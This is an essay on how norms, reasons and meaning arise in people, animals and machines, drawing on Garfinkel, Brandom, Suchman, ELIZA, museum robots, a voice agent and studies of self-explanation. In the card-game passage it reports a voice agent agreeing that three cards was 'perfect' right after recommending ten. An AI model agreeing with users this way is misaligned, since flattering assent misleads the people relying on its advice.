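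Dretske asked in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) when an inner state has the job of indicating something. A thermostat's coil controls the boiler because it indicates the temperature, but engineers connected the two for that reason. A blue jay makes such a connection itself, through learning. If it eats a monarch butterfly and vomits, it avoids butterflies with that pattern afterwards. If it then refuses a tasty butterfly that looks similar, it has made a mistake by a standard that came from its own learning. Dretske's example of a tasty lookalike was the viceroy, but biologists have since found that viceroys taste bad too, so refusing one may not be a mistake.

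It is often hard to say exactly what something's function is. In an earlier paper, Dretske discussed bacteria with internal magnets that steer them, in the northern hemisphere, down towards the oxygen-poor water they need. If somebody holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that their magnets wrongly indicated where the oxygen-poor water was, or that they correctly indicated the direction of the magnetic field. Evolution seems to support both descriptions. The candle under the thermostat raised the same difficulty, with a manufacturer in place of evolution. A speaker can get around it by saying which of the two she meant and accepting the consequences.

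Function-based norms show that something can make a mistake even if it can't give reasons. Brandom's argument then supports only a narrower claim, that people bind themselves by norms as well as being subject to them. The jay, by contrast, can't be reasoned out of its mistake. On these theories, if learning can give a bird standards of its own, it isn't clear why it could never give them to a machine.

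### Stages between reacting and reasoning

Sellars suggested how something that merely conforms to norms might come to follow them. In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), he separated rules about how things ought to be from rules about what somebody ought to do. For example, a clock ought to chime on the quarter hour. The clock doesn't follow that rule, but its owner can follow another, that she ought to make sure it chimes on time. Parents likewise make sure that their daughter says "red" when she looks at red things, long before she knows any rule. Unlike the clock, she may later follow her parents' rule herself, by correcting her little brother.

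Children start correcting others early. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) showed two- and three-year-olds a new game. A puppet then said it would play too, but did something different. Children of both ages objected, and the three-year-olds were more likely to say how the game ought to go. Like the people who accused Garfinkel's students of cheating at noughts and crosses, the children enforced a rule on somebody else, although they would probably have struggled to defend it.

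Some animals also do more than the parrot. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler (1980) played recordings of the calls with no predator present, the monkeys tended to run into trees at leopard calls, look up at eagle calls and look down at snake calls. Infants call at a wider range of things, including harmless birds, and become more selective as they grow up. A vervet's call leads others to act appropriately and can be mistaken in Millikan's sense, but nobody has reported a vervet asking another what it saw. When Josep Call (2004) hid food in one of two cups and shook the empty one, some apes chose the other. They seem to have treated the silence as ruling out one cup and supporting the other, which is a practical grasp of one of the relations Brandom says a speaker must master.

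Brandom distinguishes at least four layers of concept use, each depending on those before it, and recommends the scheme to people who study children, animals and artificial intelligence. The examples here are new.

| Layer | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | "Cold!" whenever the room is cold | A reliable response |
| Describing | "It's cold", from someone who knows that this rules out its being warm | Consequences |
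| Using a description without asserting it | "If it's cold, I'll light the fire" | She can reason from a claim that she hasn't made |
| Forming complex predicates | "Anyone who heats their own room pays for it" | A pattern, *x heats x's room*, that links two places in a sentence |

The talking thermostat is on the first layer, and the apes may have part of the second. Because there are four layers, no single line separates reacting from reasoning. But a creature that could only label things could keep adding labels without ever forming an "if" statement, so the steps between layers could themselves be differences in kind.

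In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) tries to explain how creatures like us could have started following rules. He begins with creatures that can become sensitive to instances of a property, as animals also do, and that can act jointly, teach and learn. Rule-following emerges as a by-product of these abilities, even though nobody can define the property they are tracking. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that rule-following requires something extra and mysterious. However, the explanation relies heavily on joint action. If joint action already requires expectations about other people's expectations, as Garfinkel's trust does, Pettit is starting with creatures that can do more than a thermostat can.

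### Could simpler abilities add up to talk?

Brandom asks whether someone could build the ability to talk from abilities that don't involve talking. His model is long division. A person can learn to multiply and subtract without being able to divide, and to do long division she then needs only a procedure for when to do each. Brandom treats artificial intelligence as the claim that talking breaks down in the same way. If something really can't be told apart from other speakers in conversation, however long and wide-ranging, he sees no point in denying that it is talking.

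Brandom nevertheless doubts that talking can be broken down into simpler abilities in this way, because speakers have to revise their beliefs. When the visitor mentions the window, the householder has to reconsider the heating but not the price of stamps. Language makes this difficult because it lets people invent properties without limit. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. When the fridge starts, every particle in every floor becomes a fridgeon, and someone about to walk across a floor should ignore this. She can't rule such properties out for good, though, since someone might have wired a trapdoor to the fridge. Brandom argues that only a creature with language can pick out properties like these, so only such a creature can ignore them in the relevant sense. He thinks it implausible that the skill of telling which properties are relevant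 could be built from the abilities of creatures that don't talk.

He says that this argument isn't conclusive. It relies heavily on nobody having any idea how the breakdown would go. A speaker also may not need to sort most of these properties. If she attends to the few things that usually matter, she doesn't have to consider fridgeons until somebody mentions the trapdoor.

Infants pose an obvious problem for Brandom because they begin without language and learn to talk, as our ancestors did at some point. He replies that training can produce abilities that no procedure could assemble from simpler ones. People who can draw horses may learn to draw human faces, though nobody can list the simpler skills that make up a good likeness. We can find out whether training will take a given creature from one ability to another only by trying it. He therefore argues that no procedure can assemble reasoning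 from reactions, but accepts that people have got from one to the other through training.

Brandom's lecture dates from 2007, and engineers now train machines as well as programming them. A language model is produced by training, but it runs as an algorithm, a very long sequence of multiplications, additions and other operations that a pocket calculator could perform one at a time. If such a program really can give and ask for reasons, then talk breaks down into abilities that don't involve talking, and Brandom's argument fails, even though nobody worked out the breakdown beforehand. If Brandom is right, the program can only seem to give reasons, and a long enough conversation should reveal that it can't give them.

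## Who does the work when a machine's behaviour makes sense to people?

A long conversation is a weaker test than it sounds, because people can read reasons into replies that contain none. Garfinkel demonstrated this with a person who took his answers from a list.

### Advice from a random list

In the version Garfinkel published, ten undergraduates tried what they believed was a new alternative to psychotherapy. Each described a personal problem over an intercom to a "counsellor" in another room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the line and recorded what he made of it. Garfinkel had fixed the answers beforehand with a table of random numbers. Students who asked the same number of questions got the same series of answers, whatever their problems were.

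One Jewish student had been going out with a girl who wasn't Jewish. His father didn't forbid it but was plainly unhappy. The student asked the counsellor whether he should go on seeing her, and the answer was no. Later he asked whether he should go on if his father told him to but seemed not to mean it, and the answer was yes. He said this surprised him, then supposed that the counsellor didn't quite understand what his father was like, and so treated two unconnected answers as the opinion of a sensible adviser who lacked some of the facts.

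The others did much the same. They heard the answers as replies to their questions, and when one was puzzling, they waited for a later answer to clear it up or asked another question to find out what the adviser had in mind. The couple who talked about Dana and the parking meter had used the same method, treating each remark as evidence of a pattern, though Dana's father had meant something by what he said.

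Since students with different problems got identical answers, the advice can't have come from the answers. But the students had reason to look for it there. They were at a university, had been told the man was training to be a student counsellor, and got each answer at the right moment and in the right form. In *Machine Down*, a study of Garfinkel's unpublished papers, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) trace these experiments back to 1946. They report that participants were often more satisfied with random answers, and suggest that this was because they had to work harder to make sense of them. That is plausible, but the published experiment had no comparison group with a real adviser, and it can't show how long the ten students would have gone on believing in this one.

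### ELIZA and the other violinist

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. The program searched each sentence a user typed for keywords, ranked any it found, and built a reply using the rules in a separate script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist who mostly reflects a patient's remarks back. The word "mother" could prompt a question about the user's family, and a sentence without a keyword prompted something like "Please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and she replies "Tell me about boats", he assumes she has a purpose in asking and doesn't suspect that she may never have heard of boats.

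Some of Weizenbaum's office staff knew that ELIZA was a program and still asked for time alone with it. He was dismayed and wrote that short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Others later called this the ELIZA effect.

Garfinkel thought that ELIZA's users were doing what people always do in conversation. The program interested him for a practical reason, which he set out in a 1966 grant proposal to the US Air Force. An analyst can look up the rules behind a program's remarks but not those behind a person's, so whatever sense the exchange has beyond the program's rules must come from the user.

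He spent 1967–68 at Harvard, where he worked on ELIZA with several of Weizenbaum's collaborators. At a meeting they recorded in March 1968, he said that ELIZA supplies one half of a pair, and that nobody can understand what it is doing until "you get the other violinist". Suppose a user types "My mother died in March" and ELIZA replies "Tell me more about your family." The user will probably take the reply as an invitation to talk. If the user types "My mother is picking me up at five, so I have to stop", the same rule may produce the same reply, and the user has to decide whether it is a joke, a rebuke or a fault.

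### Why Garfinkel wanted the machine to fail

Back in Los Angeles, Garfinkel and his student William Korn wrote scripts for LYRIC, a program designed to teach physics and mathematics to college students. Several seem to have been meant to cause trouble. One produced "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my". Two others shuffled the replies so that nobody could predict them, much as the random list had.

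In a 1969 run titled "Pause: Pausitives", Garfinkel himself was the user, and he typed little besides hesitations. The program asked what was on his mind. He typed "Uh" and a row of dots, and it asked him to elaborate. When he hesitated again, it replied that it understood perfectly. He typed that he was still trying to think, and it asked twice what he thought about it. He typed "Um", and it asked whether he had always felt that way. Finally he typed that he knew what he wanted to say, and paused again. The program replied that its opinion wasn't important, and then printed "MACHINE DOWN".

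A therapist might reasonably use any of these sentences, but a listener who hears "I'm thinking about what to tell" would wait. LYRIC could not wait, because it treated each press of the Enter key as a finished turn and replied. Garfinkel wanted the breakdown because trouble exposes what people normally do without noticing, which is also why he had sent students to spoil games of noughts and crosses. An ordinary user would have filled the gaps with something for the script to work on and then found a point in its replies. Garfinkel withheld that work, so the exchange showed what the program did on its own.

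The evidence is limited. Eisenmann and colleagues found fifteen LYRIC runs in the archive, and the project seems to have stopped when it didn't receive a grant. Garfinkel never explicitly explained what he was doing. "MACHINE DOWN" appears to mean that the program had crashed or shut itself down, possibly for reasons unrelated to the conversation. The replies before the crash are better evidence than the crash itself, since they continued in the same manner when there was nothing to reply to.

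On one printout, Garfinkel distinguished a "docile text", which one can study at leisure, from a conversation as someone goes through it for the first time. Anyone who reads the finished transcript can see that the replies are empty, but a user in the middle of the conversation doesn't know what will come next and has to give each reply a chance before judging it. This fairly defends users against the charge of delusion if they only found ELIZA's questions worth answering. It is a weaker defence of someone who has finished the conversation, read the script and still thinks the program was worried about him.

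### What the photocopier could detect

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied breakdowns that nobody had staged. Researchers at Xerox had attached an expert help system to a company photocopier that many people found hard to use. The system asked the user to describe the job, selected a plan for doing it, and displayed the instructions one step at a time, moving on when the copier detected that the user had completed a step. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman describes filming first-time users in pairs, so that they would tell each other what they thought was going on.

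She transcribed the films in four columns. The entries here are a simplified example in which two people copy a bound book page by page.

| Column | Example |
|---|---|
| What the users did that the machine could not detect | They frown, and one says, "We must have done it wrong" |
| What the users did that the machine could detect | They close the cover and press Start |
| What the machine showed the users | The instruction to place a page on the glass, for the second time |
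| What the designers meant by it | The first page is finished, so go on to the next |

The machine could detect only a few changes in its own state, such as a closed cover or a pressed button. The users assumed that it knew much more. They took each new display as a response to what they had just done, as they would take another person's next remark. Eisenmann and colleagues note that the users treated even the pauses as meaningful, although they knew that they were using a machine. When an instruction came up again, it could mean "do the same with the next page" or "that didn't work, try again". Between people, repeating an instruction just after someone has tried to follow it usually means that they got it wrong.

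Suchman distinguished two ways this misled users. In a false alarm, users had done everything correctly but took the display as a sign of error and began to undo their work. In a garden path, they had made a mistake, but the few actions the machine could detect still fitted the plan, so the next instruction appeared and they took it as confirmation that all was well.

People usually notice a misunderstanding within a turn or two, because each remark shows how the speaker understood the one before. When Dana's mother asked about the record store, her husband could tell what she had concluded, and he corrected her. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk turn by turn, call this kind of correction *repair*. The photocopier's users tried repair, but they made their puzzled remarks to each other, and none reached the machine. In the garden path case, they didn't know there was anything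 to repair.

More sensors would have prevented some of these failures. Engineers can now fit a microphone to anything, and one could have picked up "We must have done it wrong". But the remark would have helped only if the system could use it to reconsider what the two people thought they were doing. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues summarise Suchman's larger argument on this point as the claim that a plan is a resource people interpret as they go along, and doesn't generate their actions. The help system matched its users to a plan at the start and could not detect that they had come to understand the plan differently.

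### Speaking up for a robot

In July 2022 researchers put Pepper, a humanoid robot with a screen on its chest, in the Cité des Sciences et de l'Industrie, a large science museum in Paris. They recorded 100 encounters in the hall and 100 in a laboratory open to visitors. In *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) searched the recordings for cases where something had plainly gone wrong and a bystander explained what the robot was doing.

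In one exchange, a man asked Pepper for a joke and it said nothing. His companions explained that it hadn't finished its dance and that he was disturbing it. Pepper then said that anyone who wanted it to stop dancing had only to say "stop dancing". The man did, and Pepper replied that it couldn't stop because it wasn't dancing. Everybody laughed, and one of the companions said that it was trolling him. The companion had interpreted two contradictory sentences as a prank, which would require Pepper to have a good grasp of what the man expected.

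The other case involved a girl called Emilie in the transcript. A man had asked what the name "Pepper" meant, and the robot had given a long explanation. Emilie laughed and jumped towards it, and Pepper said "Pardon?" Its programmers had made it say this whenever it picked up a sound without recognisable words. Emilie protested that she hadn't said anything. The two adults with her replied that this was the problem, because Pepper had introduced itself and she hadn't, and that she should give her name. She did. Pepper had explained its name in answer to the man's question, and the explanation became the first half of an introduction only after the adults described it as one.

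Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that calling such a robot "social" before anyone has met it credits the machine with something that people produce on the spot. Their two examples support this well, but were chosen because they showed the practice, so they can't be used to judge how common it is. The adults were also teaching a child manners. A robot with a name was useful for that, and they needn't have believed that Pepper was waiting to hear the child's name.

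A film from a German dinner party shows even more clearly the difference between finding a sense in a machine's behaviour and believing that the machine meant it. In *Reconfiguring HRI*, an essay on how to study human–robot interaction, Pelikan describes a guest, Ulrich, playing with Cozmo, a small toy robot that can learn faces. He gave his name twice, asked for the robot's name twice, and got only noises. When Cozmo finally began to scan his face, it made a "ding" like a microwave oven's. Ulrich seems to have taken this as the end of the matter. He picked up his glass and asked whether the robot liked the local beer. Cozmo then played the animation its designers had made for when it has met somebody new, with happy sounds, smiling eyes and a waving arm. Ulrich translated this as "oh yes" and then as "full agreement", and his wife added that the robot was almost rolling over with joy.

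Most of the other people Pelikan filmed waited for Cozmo to confirm that it had learnt their faces, so people usually understood what the designers meant. Ulrich's different interpretation doesn't look like an error, since the whole table was laughing and he was encouraging it. But the joke worked only because the animation came where an answer was expected, like the counsellor's random "yes".

Visitors can also treat a robot as something between a person and a thing. In *Robots as addressable non-persons*, Muhle (2024) analyses how two museum visitors dealt with a humanoid robot. They put it in a category he calls "addressable non-persons", which they could speak to without counting as people.

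### Keeping quiet near a voice agent

The robots of 2022 drew their sentences from prepared scripts. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) compared one of those Pepper encounters with eleven recordings from 2025 of people in Brittany talking to the voice mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's language model, while they played cards or read the newspaper. The language model composed far better sentences than Pepper could, but both systems timed their speech in much the same way. Software marked each moment of sound as speech or not speech. When the speech had stopped for long enough, the system treated the turn as finished and replied, and any new speech interrupted the reply.

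The systems that Rudaz and colleagues describe treated all speech they picked up as addressed to them, which the researchers call the omnirelevance of speech. When people talk to each other, a listener says "mm" or "right" to show that the other should go on, and two people at a table can exchange a word without inviting a third to answer. The researchers show how people came to arrange their own conduct around how the systems responded.

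In the museum, a man leaned towards Pepper and spoke to it loudly and distinctly, then turned to his companion and spoke so softly that the researchers' equipment barely caught it. When Pepper finished an arm movement with its fist in the air, he looked at it, hesitantly raised his own fist, and said goodbye with a little thrust of the hand. For a moment the two seemed to share a farewell gesture. Soon afterwards he said a last "salut", which in French can mean either "bye" or "hello", and turned away. Pepper replied "bonjour" and repeated the same arm movements as the visitors were leaving.

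The card players were more practised. A beginner, Cédric, was learning the game from the voice agent on his phone, and two friends who already knew it sat with him. When he asked how many cards each player should get, one friend held up three fingers and mouthed the word. The agent answered that players generally start with ten. The friends exchanged glances, shook their heads and whispered too quietly for the phone to pick up. Cédric then told the agent that they preferred three, and it replied that three was perfect to start with. One friend smiled and laughed very quietly. He was also one of the researchers, but the others had been managing the phone in the same way.

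Emma, who had lost her central vision and had never used a voice agent before, held the phone over her newspaper and asked the agent to read to her. She said "yes", "all right" and "okay" in the gaps, as a considerate listener would, and five times her encouragement cut the reading off. The agent didn't detect a "yes" that she whispered, so it kept reading. After the fifth interruption she clicked her tongue and twisted her mouth, and she gave no more encouragement for the several minutes that remained. Rudaz and colleagues think the grimace marked her own "there you go" as a slip. One grimace can't establish that, but her silence afterwards is good evidence that she had learned what to avoid.

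When Garfinkel's students broke the expectations of ordinary talk, the people they were talking to demanded an explanation. Emma complained once, when she got a summary instead of the text, but she did not ask for an explanation of the interruptions and instead changed her own behaviour, as people do with a door that sticks.

These recordings are also evidence that people don't supply all of the sense. When Emma objected that she wanted the article itself, the next reply promised the full text. Cédric's "three cards" changed the instructions that followed. A random list could not have responded in this way, and ELIZA's keywords could have done very little of it. The people at the table still did nearly all the work of deciding who was talking to whom and when, but the language model produced much of the content by itself. The model called three cards perfect soon after recommending ten, which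 suggests that its agreement wasn't worth much, but it was still responding to what Cédric had said.

### Homes that open their own windows

People need to do little work to make sense of a plain thermostat. Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019) ran two workshops on imagined autonomous homes, reported in *Breaching the future*. When one participant remarked that nobody understands what goes on inside a gas boiler, another replied that people do understand the thermostat, "because it is really simple". Extra abilities can make a thermostat harder to understand. The paper cites earlier research which found that owners of the Nest thermostat, a model that predicts when people will be at home, often had trouble understanding what it was doing.

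The workshops adapted Garfinkel's breaching experiments to machines that didn't exist yet. Thirty-two people took part: twenty university staff, who were offered free pizza, and twelve visitors to a technology festival. They watched slides about a man called Donald, whose home regulated the temperature without troubling him in a cheerful version of the story but opened its windows at times that seemed random to him in a gloomy one. At first the participants liked the technology and dismissed the problems as temporary faults, but they began to have doubts when they imagined it in their own homes.

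One participant, whom the transcript calls Sarah, immediately tried to make sense of what Donald's house did, as the students had done with the counsellor. She guessed that the windows were opening when it got too hot and closing when it got too cold. David asked who had decided what "too hot" meant for Donald, and argued that if the windows seemed random to Donald, the system wasn't behaving properly. Both wanted a reason for the house's behaviour, but Sarah was prepared to supply one herself, while David thought the system should give Donald one.

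A good reason wouldn't have satisfied the others, who pointed out that an open window is unwelcome when nobody is at home, when somebody is trying to listen to something beside a busy road, or when there are big bees outside. Nilsson and colleagues therefore separate *computational accountability*, which means that people can tell what a system is doing and why, from *social accountability*, which means that what it does is appropriate in the circumstances. People could understand exactly why a house opened its windows, and the open windows could still let in a burglar. There were also worries about whose interests the house served. For example, if it ordered a spare part for the washing machine, the part might suit the manufacturer better than the owner.

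The researchers had written the slides to provoke comment, and people often tolerate in practice what they object to in a workshop. But the comments do show what people expect before they have had to adapt. Emma's recording shows how quickly a person can give up an expectation that a machine doesn't meet.

How a machine talks also affects whom people blame. In *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances*, Kianzad, Kim and colleagues asked fifteen people to watch videos of a voice-controlled washing machine that always failed its user in the end. They use "accountability" more narrowly than Garfinkel, to mean taking ownership of an outcome. The more the machine decided by itself, the more satisfied viewers were, and the more they held it accountable for the failure. They held it less accountable when it justified its recommendations. With so few viewers the result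 is only suggestive, but it raises the possibility that a manufacturer could add explanations to an appliance mainly to shift blame to its owner.

### Borrowed competence and shared achievement

On one reading of this evidence, machines seem competent only because of what people do. People attribute a purpose to ELIZA's question, treat Pepper's contradiction as a prank and stay silent long enough for ChatGPT to finish a sentence. When they stop doing this kind of work, as Garfinkel did with LYRIC and the visitors did with Pepper, only a device going through its movements is left. Rudaz and colleagues find that the effort of keeping such exchanges going falls overwhelmingly on people.

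Eisenmann and colleagues accept most of these facts but draw a different conclusion. They argue that nobody can read another participant's mind, whether that participant is a person, a machine or a spirit. On their account, meaning comes from what participants do with each other's turns, both in human conversation and in talk with machines, so human conversation isn't a genuine meeting of minds that talk with machines only imitates. Suchman moved in a similar direction in the 2007 edition of her book, where, as Webb and colleagues report, she treated agency as distributed and enacted rather than located inside people or artefacts. If human agency also has to be achieved with other people's help, a machine's need for help doesn't set it apart.

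Garfinkel's first experiment supports this more directly than his work with computers does. The counsellor was a person who could have understood every word the students told him, but that would not have changed his answers, which came from a list. The students interpreted those answers as advice by the same methods they would have used with a good or bad adviser. Parents similarly answer infants' babbling as if it were a remark, and nobody takes this as evidence that the infants will never talk.

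The second reading is wrong if it means that the contributions don't matter. Two violinists produce a duet together, but either can still find out who is out of tune by asking the other to stop. The infant who relies on a parent's competence will soon refuse, correct and misunderstand on her own. Dana's parents could each correct the other. In the recordings with Pepper, humans made every successful correction, and the robot's own "Pardon?" led to one only because two adults made use of it.

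Recordings are good evidence about this division of labour because they can show who notices trouble, who puts it right, and whether a machine's next output changes when its user has misunderstood. They can also show the division shifting, as it did between Pepper's scripts and the language model. A future system might wait while somebody thinks, ignore remarks meant for others and notice when its user is acting on a misunderstanding. People would then have less work to do, and the case for mere borrowing would be weaker. The field studies therefore describe particular machines and can't establish that every machine must depend on people in this way.

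The films show much less about what a machine is doing when it does its share of the work. Rudaz and colleagues distinguish the norms of turn-taking, which people use and enforce, from a model that estimates from past conversations when a change of speaker is likely. They argue that such a model can't be said to use the norms, however well its timing fits them. They may be right, but the films don't show it. The claim depends on knowing how the models work and on a view about what using a norm involves. Even their explanation of why the voice agent kept interrupting itself relied largely on OpenAI's technical documentation, since the company hadn't published the exact method.

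In 1964 Garfinkel and the conversation analyst Harvey Sacks argued about a similar limit with the sociologist Erving Goffman. Goffman said that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should be able to say so. Garfinkel replied that a sociologist had better believe in them, because the job was to explain how people make witches real and consequential for one another. This is sound advice about fieldwork. A sociologist who starts by calling villagers deluded will learn little about how they decide who is a witch, just as Weizenbaum learned little about why his staff wanted to be alone with ELIZA. But it matters to a woman accused of witchcraft whether she poisoned the well, and even a complete account of how the village came to treat her as a witch would leave that open.

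Other definitions have the same problem. According to *Carving Up Participation*, an essay on how people make sense of artificial minds, the disciplines concerned have not agreed on what part non-humans play in social interaction. The essay discusses a definition by the philosopher Hanne De Jaegher and her colleagues, under which a robot could be a genuine participant provided it is autonomous. But they tie autonomy closely to the way living things maintain themselves, and no recording of a conversation could show whether a robot maintains itself in this way.

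Pelikan says the method focuses less on what a person or a robot may have privately intended than on what is publicly evident at the time. It therefore treats people and machines alike, which is a strength in a description, but it would not reveal a difference in what produces their conduct. A film of the dinner party shows that Cozmo's animation came at the right moment to be an answer about beer, but one has to ask the people who programmed Cozmo to learn that the animation had nothing to do with beer.

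## Do people and machines report truly on why they acted?

Cozmo's programmers could explain its animation because they had written it. A psychologist who wants to check a shopper's explanation for choosing one pair of stockings over another has no program to consult, and needs another way to find out what influenced the choice. Psychologists usually vary one feature of the situation between groups of people. If the groups behave differently, that feature is part of the cause, and the psychologists can check whether people mention it when they explain what they did.

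### Stockings, detergent and spilled coffee

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) questioned whether people can observe the causes of their own judgments at all. In what looked like a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

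In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later did a word association task that included naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even this is weak evidence that they had noticed the effect, because for some words many more students reported being influenced than probably were.

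People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than students who watched it without the noise, yet 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such judgments, not by consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have worked out why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. If people explain their judgments this way, an outsider who knows the situation only from a description should be able to explain them about as well as they can.

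Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Versions of the file differed in whether the applicant was described as attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how these five factors had affected each judgment. A second group, who saw no file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgments. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

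| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the outsiders correctly identified what had influenced the readers' judgment of intelligence, where most people would expect a good academic record to count. Both groups were wrong about the other judgments, in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard for awareness, which requires a report to be both correct and more accurate than an outsider's guess.

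These results are not decisive. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors, so a change in one average could change it substantially. Psychologists who later reanalysed the study objected to its statistical tests and found evidence that the readers did have some access to their mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective, argues that their own data could reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted, and describes the comparison with outsiders as confounded. Two groups can also agree without having reached their answers in the same way. For example, a man who drops a hot pan knows why he dropped it because he felt the heat, while someone who reads that the pan was hot can infer the same reason.

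Ben Newell and David Shanks also offered a simpler explanation for the stocking choices in a 2014 review, suggesting that position may have affected them only indirectly. If a shopper looks from left to right and switches to each new pair that seems no worse than the last, she will end up with the pair on the right. She never considered where the stockings lay, so she can truthfully deny that position was her reason. Nisbett and Wilson had suspected a shopping habit of this sort. But a shopper who explained her choice by praising the knit was still mistaken, since all four pairs had the same knit.

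Nisbett and Wilson admitted picking situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that the studies couldn't show that people are never accurate. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that someone can give a sincere and fluent explanation seconds after a choice and leave out something that affected it.

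### Explaining a choice one didn't make

A difference between groups can't show that any particular shopper was wrong, since some people would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. A team led from Lund University in Sweden found a way to detect when an individual's explanation was wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

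The researchers dropped two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swapped rounds. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of them, or 13%. Including every swap that they later claimed to have suspected, participants detected at most 26%. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed at most 27% of swaps at the time.

Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of their answers fitted only the new photograph. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman said he had chosen the woman in the new photograph for her dark hair. Other answers still fitted the original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Raters who didn't know which rounds involved a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations given after a swap and those given without one. People questioned their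 own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a swap. The Lund group later had people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly switched the samples. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when bitter grapefruit jam replaced cinnamon-apple.

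Hall, Johansson and colleagues replied to critics in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). They observed that nobody was running a research programme that continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, and offered choice blindness, their name for the effect, as the remedy. In 2005 they had already raised the radical possibility that, if explanations of real and swapped choices look alike, people may make up the ordinary ones too. That doesn't follow, because a made-up explanation can look just like a true one. But the likeness does mean that confidence and detail are poor signs that an explanation is true.

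Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but before the swap, an interviewer helped some participants describe in detail how they had made their choice. These participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. The interview may have improved their memory of the face, their access to their reasons, or both. Either way, the usual failure to notice the swap depends partly on how people choose and remember.

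### Justifying an act and reporting its cause

Some people who gave these explanations may not have been trying to report a cause, so their answers may not be failed reports. When an experimenter hands you a photograph and asks why you chose it, you may think you are being asked what is attractive about the face, and "She has dark hair" is a good answer to that. Anscombe's question "Why?" also calls for something that counts in favour of the act, which a description of brain activity wouldn't supply. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. On their view, it isn't surprising that the reasons people give are a poor record of mental causes.

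Donald Davidson identified the difficulty with this reply in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A person can have a good reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a manager turns down an applicant who lacks the required licence, but would have overlooked this if he had liked her accent. The missing licence justifies the rejection, but the applicant can complain that it wasn't why he rejected her, and she could support this by finding people he had hired without a licence. When the manager says he rejected her "because" she had no licence, he is making a claim about what moved him, even if he says it to defend himself.

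The reply therefore works better for the participants who chose photographs than for the shoppers who chose stockings. Dark hair is at least a feature of the face the participant is holding, whereas a better knit neither caused the shopper's choice nor justified it.

The reasons people give do often match the causes of their actions. Nisbett and Wilson mention a driver who says he stopped because the light was changing. The same people taught him to stop at lights and to cite them as reasons, so his explanation is likely to be true whether or not he can observe his own thinking. When people have shaped their conduct to fit reasons that others accept, an accepted reason will often describe that conduct correctly.

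### Programs that kept a record

Some early programs explained their actions more faithfully than the shoppers did. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, which moved coloured blocks on a simulated table in response to typed English. The program broke each request into goals and smaller goals, and stored every step with the goal it served. When a user asked why it had cleared off a block, it looked up the goal stored with that step and answered that it had done so to put the block on a large green cube. If the user kept asking why, it gave the next higher goal each time until it reached the user's request.

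MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred if–then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It prompted a doctor for facts about the patient, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was evaluating. If the doctor typed WHY again, it displayed the rule that needed the first rule's result.

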